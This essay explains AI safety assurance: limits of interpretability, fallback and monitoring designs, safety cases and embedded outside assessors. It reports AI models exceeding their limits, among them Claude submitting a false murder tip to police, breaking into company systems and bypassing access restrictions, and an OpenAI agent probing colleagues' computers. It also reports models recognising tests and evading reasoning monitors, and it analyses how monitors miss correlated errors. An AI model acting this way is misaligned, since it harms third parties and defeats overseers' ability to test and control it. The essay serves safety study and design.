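Supporters of full mechanistic understanding, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, want to reverse-engineer models completely. They argue that a partial account can't rule out a hidden failure in the part it leaves out, which is right if the aim is a guarantee. Gao proposes measuring progress by how faithfully features and circuits account for behaviour, starting with lenient tests and making them stricter. Some researchers also train networks with very few connections, which makes them easier to understand. But most results come from small models, and full understanding of a leading model is currently out of reach. Full understanding may be unnecessary for a narrow model. For example, a verifier can already prove useful properties of a collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters without anyone explaining how the network works.

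Supporters of pragmatic interpretability choose a safety task and use whatever method works, whether or not it involves a model's internals. One example is the check for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can measure success and compare each method with a simple alternative, as the DeepMind team did. But a method that works on today's tasks may fail on a more capable model, and without a deeper explanation, researchers may have little warning.

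Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team and favours pragmatic work, argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. The tools make errors, and failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. This is a convincing argument against relying on interpretability alone, but behavioural tests that find no deception are also weak evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested.

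Research could settle a disagreement over whether studying a model's internals can reveal something that no feasible set of examples can. Marks gives the example of a model whose answers may reflect either what it represents as true or what it predicts a person would believe. The two mechanisms produce the same answer when the person is right, and nobody can label the examples needed to tell them apart when the correct answer is unknown. Marks thinks interpretability could help because it might identify the mechanisms without such labels. In the same discussion, another commenter doubted that the problem would arise if researchers put as much effort into creating suitable data as into interpretability. The commenter is probably right about mammograms, since a biopsy can usually show whether cancer is present. Marks's argument is stronger for an AI that gives scientific or military advice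 its users can't check.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In AuditBench, the best tool found the planted behaviour in 58% of attempts, with ten guesses per attempt, and it didn't use the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from reading activations for prediction. Current results are therefore well short of the goal, particularly on reliability.

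Even a perfect score on AuditBench would not show that the goal had been met. If a tool found the planted behaviour in all 56 models, and each model counted as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 5%. But the models contain only 14 different behaviours, and counting each behaviour as one trial raises the bound to about 19%. Either figure would apply only to problems that resemble the planted ones, and nobody has a representative collection of problems that arose naturally.

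Progress could be quick, because AI agents can now do much of the investigating. Karvonen and colleagues' system can complete an investigation for one or two dollars. The investigator in AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools. But much stronger models gained nothing from internal tools in the prediction test. If AI developers can detect most model problems by the end of 2027, automated experiments on behaviour will probably have contributed more than methods that read a model's internals.

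## Monitoring, fallback and the combined case for safety

However well developers investigate a model before release, some problems will remain when a hospital or power company starts using it. Engineers had the same trouble with complicated software long before neural networks, and one of their solutions was to stop relying on the complicated part. If a simpler component can overrule the model, engineers can guarantee how the whole system will behave without guaranteeing anything about the model.

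A monitor checks the system while it runs and raises an alarm or triggers a safer mode. A fallback is the simpler controller or routine that then takes over. Hard limits are rules in ordinary code that block certain actions regardless of the model's output. Human approval means a person must accept an action before it happens. Qi and colleagues list monitors, permission checks and human approval among the standard parts of an AI agent, along with rollback, which reverses an action that turns out to be wrong. Rollback can restore an edited patient record but can't undo giving a patient a drug.

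### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex design in the 1990s. An unverified advanced controller runs the system nearly all the time, and a switch gives control to a simple, verified controller whenever the system gets close to a safety boundary. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of a similar approach, because it backs up its sophisticated flight controls with simpler ones based on those of the older 747.

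Take a drone that must never fly lower than 100 metres. A neural network steers it, and the simple controller can only pull it out of a descent. The switch has to work out how much height the drone would lose if the network did its worst just before the handover:

height lost = vτ + ½bτ² + (v + bτ)² / 2a.

Here v is the current speed of descent, τ is the delay before the simple controller takes effect, b is the greatest downward acceleration the network could command during that delay, and a is the upward acceleration of the recovery. The first two terms give the height lost during the delay, and the last gives the height lost while pulling out. With v = 20 metres per second, τ = 0.5 seconds, b = 4 and a = 5 (both in metres per second squared), the drone loses 10 + 0.5 + 48.4 metres, or about 59, so the switch must act by 159 metres. At twice the speed of descent, the drone loses about 197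 metres and the switch must act by 297. A fixed trigger height of 160 metres would therefore be enough for the first descent, but in the second the drone would hit the ground before it could pull out.

The guarantee holds because the drone is always in a recoverable situation, meaning one in which the simple controller could take over and keep it above 100 metres from then on. The drone starts its mission at altitude, in a recoverable situation. At every moment after that, the simple controller takes over unless the network's next action is certain to leave the drone in a recoverable situation. This reasoning does not depend on the network's weights, so the guarantee holds even if someone has planted a backdoor in them. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller, the switch and the formula.

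They also have to get the numbers right. If ice reduces a from 5 to 4, the drone loses 71 metres instead of 59 and dips 12 metres below the floor. The property also covers only altitude, so a drone that stays above 100 metres can still photograph the wrong village.

The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement with a human as the unverified controller. Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried software that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out. Its designers made it act as late as possible because pilots would have resented a system that often took over the controls.

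On a power grid, the neural network might choose how much power to send along each line. Lines sag as they heat up, and a sagging line can touch a tree. Suppose a line must stay below 90°C and never heats faster than 2°C a minute. The monitor reads its temperature once a minute, and the simple controller takes three minutes to cut the flow. The line could warm by 2 × (1 + 3) = 8°C before it starts to cool, so the switch must act at 82°C. If the monitor took a reading only every five minutes, the switch would have to act at 74°C, which would leave more of the line's capacity unused.

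### A boundary to measure and time to switch

Both examples rely on an instrument that measures how close the system is to its limit, an altimeter in one and a thermometer in the other. No comparable instrument measures how close a chatbot's answer is to harming a patient. A second AI model can estimate this, and a probe of the first model's activations might do so with little compute, but the switch then depends on another unverified component.

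The fallback must also have time to work. A line takes minutes to overheat, but other faults on a grid spread much faster. In April 2025 the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute once large generators began to disconnect, which would have been too little time for an operator to review and approve a response. With insulin pumps, the fallback itself is slow to take effect. A sensor can measure a patient's glucose every five minutes, which is often enough, but insulin already in the body keeps working for hours after the pump stops. Some pumps therefore stop delivering insulin when they predict low glucose instead of waiting for it to occur.

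Sometimes there is no safe fallback. A weapon can usually hold its fire, but if a ship's missile defence does so during an attack, the ship may be lost. A clinical chatbot can refer a patient to a nurse, but there may be no nurse available at night.

Human approval is easiest to arrange where people already make the decisions. The Smith Institute's *Trustworthy AI series, part two* describes forecasting tools that the consultancy built for Britain's grid operator. The tools attach a measure of uncertainty to each recommendation, and the operator's staff make the final decision. This is a supplier's account of its own work and gives no figures on how many bad recommendations the staff caught. Approval also takes time. If a hospital's AI agent proposes 400 actions a day and a nurse needs three minutes to check each one properly, the hospital needs 20 hours of nursing a day for the checks. In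 practice it would either reserve approval for the riskiest actions or have nurses approve actions without checking them properly.

### Two layers of checks on a heart-failure agent

ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme will try several of these safeguards together. It aims to build an AI agent that supports people with heart failure between appointments, provides some care on its own and calls in clinicians when necessary. According to ARPA-H, the programme will last four years and cost $62.7 million, and the teams building the agents must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts.

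One of these teams, Updoc, separates conversation from clinical authority. A language model talks to the patient and proposes actions. A system of rules written by clinicians checks each one against approved protocols before it is carried out. For instance, the model might propose a higher dose of a blood pressure drug. The rules might allow this only if the patient's blood pressure is high enough, a recent blood test shows normal potassium and the dose hasn't changed for two weeks.

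This is about as close as a clinic can get to Simplex, because it replaces the question of whether advice is safe with several questions that measurements can answer. A patient who gets the model to recommend something unsafe still can't get the dose changed. But the rules depend on accurate readings, and some of those may come from a patient with a badly fitted blood pressure cuff. The rules also check only the actions the model proposes, so they can't help if a patient mentions that she now sleeps sitting up, a warning sign of worsening heart failure, and the model proposes nothing.

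A supervisor that examines whole conversations could catch that silence. Stanford University is building one, meant to work for any disease, to monitor the agents after deployment. Its first stage filters out unusual cases, its second applies rules, and its third is an auditing agent that researches a case in depth and gives a reason for each claim, which people can inspect. Each stage uses more computing power than the one before, so the audit is presumably reserved for the few cases that need it.

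This saving carries a risk, because a harmful reply that looks ordinary may never reach the auditor if each stage passes on only the cases it flags. If the first stage flags 90% of harmful replies, the second flags 95% of those, and the auditor recognises 98% of those it receives, the whole supervisor catches 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%. Improving the auditor to 100% would raise this by less than two percentage points. Improving the lightweight first stage would help more, but detectors of unfamiliar inputs are known to miss errors on familiar-looking ones.

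ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to independently evaluate the programme. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, will run the agents in shadow mode and in randomised trials. Those trials should be much more informative than descriptions of the design.

### When the monitor fails on the same cases

Adding a monitor seems to reduce errors enormously. Imagine that a heart-failure agent gives harmful advice in 1% of cases, and that its monitor misses 5% of harmful advice. Multiplying the two gives

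0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

so only 0.05% of cases, or 5 in 10,000, end in harmful advice that nobody stops.

The multiplication is valid only if 5% is the monitor's miss rate on the errors that this agent makes. Those errors aren't a random sample of bad advice. They probably cluster among unusual patients, such as those with a rare combination of drugs, because the agent's training data contained few of them. If the monitor learned from similar data, it will be weak on the same patients. If it misses 60% of the agent's actual errors, then

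0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006,

and 0.6% of cases end in harm, or 60 in 10,000. That is 12 times the first figure, although neither component has become worse at the job its developer tested it for.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or teams independently write the same program, then ran every version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Two language models trained on much of the same internet text are likely to share more blind spots than those programmers did.

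A monitor should be as different as possible from the model it checks, so that the two are less likely to fail together. A thermometer on a power line doesn't learn from data, so bad training data can't mislead both it and a neural network that forecasts demand. Rules written by clinicians are also fairly independent of a language model, but a second copy of that model with different instructions is not.

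Testers need genuine errors to measure the dependence. A monitor must catch all of about 60 such errors to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 5%, by the rule of three. If the agent errs in 1% of cases, testers must establish the right answer in about 6,000 cases to find 60 errors. Planting errors takes less work, but planted errors may be easier to spot.

OpenAI used real incidents to test a new monitoring system for its own agents. It replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had taken actions that it shouldn't have. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one of those, the model had, without good reason, connected to other computers and tried to connect to some that belonged to other employees. The test is sensible, but a replay covers only kinds of misbehaviour that someone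 has already noticed. Watching agents closely is also computationally demanding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

### When most alarms are false

A monitor can also fail by raising too many alarms. Consider one that looks for tampering with meter readings, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 batches. It detects 99% of tampering and wrongly flags 1% of honest batches. In a million batches:

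| | Batches | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 100 | 99 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. An engineer who investigates about 100 false alarms for every real one will start to ignore all of them, and the monitor's 99% sensitivity will be of little use.

Better sensitivity barely helps here. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half the alarms correct. A second, equally accurate check on every flagged batch would have the same effect, provided the two checks' errors are independent.

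For this reason, Anthropic used two stages when it searched its own records for signs that models had reached the internet during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, because one person reading one a minute would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but a Claude model reviewing Claude's transcripts is not a fully independent monitor.

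The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. A company could accept several a week if each one only moves a power line to a more expensive setting for ten minutes, but even one a year may be too many if it disconnects a town.

### What a safety case adds

No single safeguard makes a system safe, so someone has to show that they do so together. A safety case starts from a claim about a particular use, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the power line, it might look like this:

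| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The line never heats faster than 2°C a minute | Physics and weather records | A hotter, stiller day than any on record |
| The thermometer is right | Regular calibration | An intruder who alters its readings |
| The simple controller cuts the flow within three minutes | Proof and trials on the line | A change to the grid since the trials |
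| The switch works when needed | 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure | Real emergencies that differ from the simulations |

The line is safe only if all four claims are true. If engineers are 95% sure of each, and their doubts are unrelated, they should be only about 81% (0.95⁴) sure that all four are true. The table is useful largely because it makes that weakness easy to find, so a regulator can ask about the thermometer rather than whether the AI is "trustworthy".

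British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that a plane with such a long record must be safe. People who write a safety case to justify a decision that has already been made tend to find evidence that supports it.

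### Tests on real websites

An AI safety case usually relies heavily on tests, which may not resemble real use. Sometimes the testers don't know which systems their test is connected to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

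On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

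The safeguards that might have helped were all missing or late. Claude was told not to submit anything "destructive", a word with no measurable boundary, whereas ordinary code can block all form submissions without judging any of them. Nobody had to approve the tip before it was sent. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that monitoring found it only on 28 September, 72 days later. The police, who had missed the tip because it went to spam, called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is right to check the monitoring before restoring access, but doing so now also amounts to an admission that the earlier tests depended on monitoring nobody had shown to work.

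In the more serious incidents that Anthropic had disclosed earlier, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. A safety case for those tests would have included the claim "the model cannot reach the internet", and the rest of the case would have depended on that claim being true.

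### Models that recognise tests

According to Anthropic, Claude tended in those incidents to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that recognises when it is being tested undermines safety cases more directly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

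Test results with no failures are less informative if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. With 3,000 failure-free trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 90% of the trials as tests and was careful only in those, just the other 300 show its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, the trials give no bound on its ordinary failure rate. Testers can't apply this correction reliably because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

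This problem doesn't meaningfully affect a mammogram model, which has no reason to treat a test image differently from a patient's. For a general-purpose model, the most natural remedy is to collect evidence from real use, such as through shadow deployment. Developers can also replay real conversations, or suppress the model's internal signs of test recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

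### A case for last month's model

An update can invalidate a safety case. The proof about the power line still holds for a new version of the neural network because it never depended on the network, but almost none of the other evidence carries over. If a clinic relies on 3,000 clean trials of one version of a chatbot, and the supplier releases a new version every month, the clinic needs 36,000 trials a year to keep the same bound. A platform such as Stormbreaker can make repeated tests cheaper, but somebody still has to judge the answers.

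This favours resting as much of the safety case as possible on parts that rarely change. Updoc's rules, and the evidence that they block dangerous doses, could stay the same through ten versions of the language model. Each version would need new evidence that it notices a patient's warning signs. A monitor would also need retesting, because the new version may make different errors from those the monitor was good at catching.

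### OpenAI adopts safety cases

OpenAI started to apply the idea to training its own models in late 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores for its actions). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

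The guidelines are meant to prevent the kind of complacency that the Nimrod review found. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* explains that another member of the team must write a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, and the people responsible for the training run must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a flaw, such as a new security hole, that could invalidate the case. These are good rules, but everyone with a veto works for the company, which has strong commercial reasons to continue training.

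In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and release. Research models train without internet access, and the work stops automatically if a monitor detects that one has gained access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. As with the drone, whether that is fast enough depends on how much can go wrong in the meantime. A model that sends one command a second could send 35 more after the order, and the 35 seconds do not include any delay before someone gives it.

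OpenAI's safety cases concern the risks of training and running its models. A hospital that buys access to a model would still need a safety case about its own patients, and could cite OpenAI's evidence for only a small part of it.

### Outside assessors

A safety case is more convincing if someone with no stake in the result has tried to find flaws in it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside is no longer enough, because the model may recognise the tests, some of the worst risks arise inside the company long before release, and much depends on procedures that outside tests can't examine. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deception, cites an incident in the summer in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and says tests of the final version couldn't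 have caught it.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff will work inside the company.

| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and later its monitors |
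| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | What a model's internals reveal during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will send six people for four months. Transluce's staff can read the safety case documents directly during their six-week pilot, which starts in early December. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment and controls its own report. But OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

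Critics say this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees are the people who can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this without being forced, but agrees that the arrangements don't keep Altman's promise.

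The critics are right about access. The false assumptions in the Anthropic incidents concerned network settings and gaps in a search, which an assessor would be more likely to learn about from an engineer than from a model's answers. The length of an assessment matters too, because a six-week review provides little evidence about a model that changes in the seventh week. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and assessors try to verify or falsify each one. That approach would suit a hospital's safety case just as well, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory could do something similar for ADVOCATE if the teams write down precise claims before their trials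 begin.
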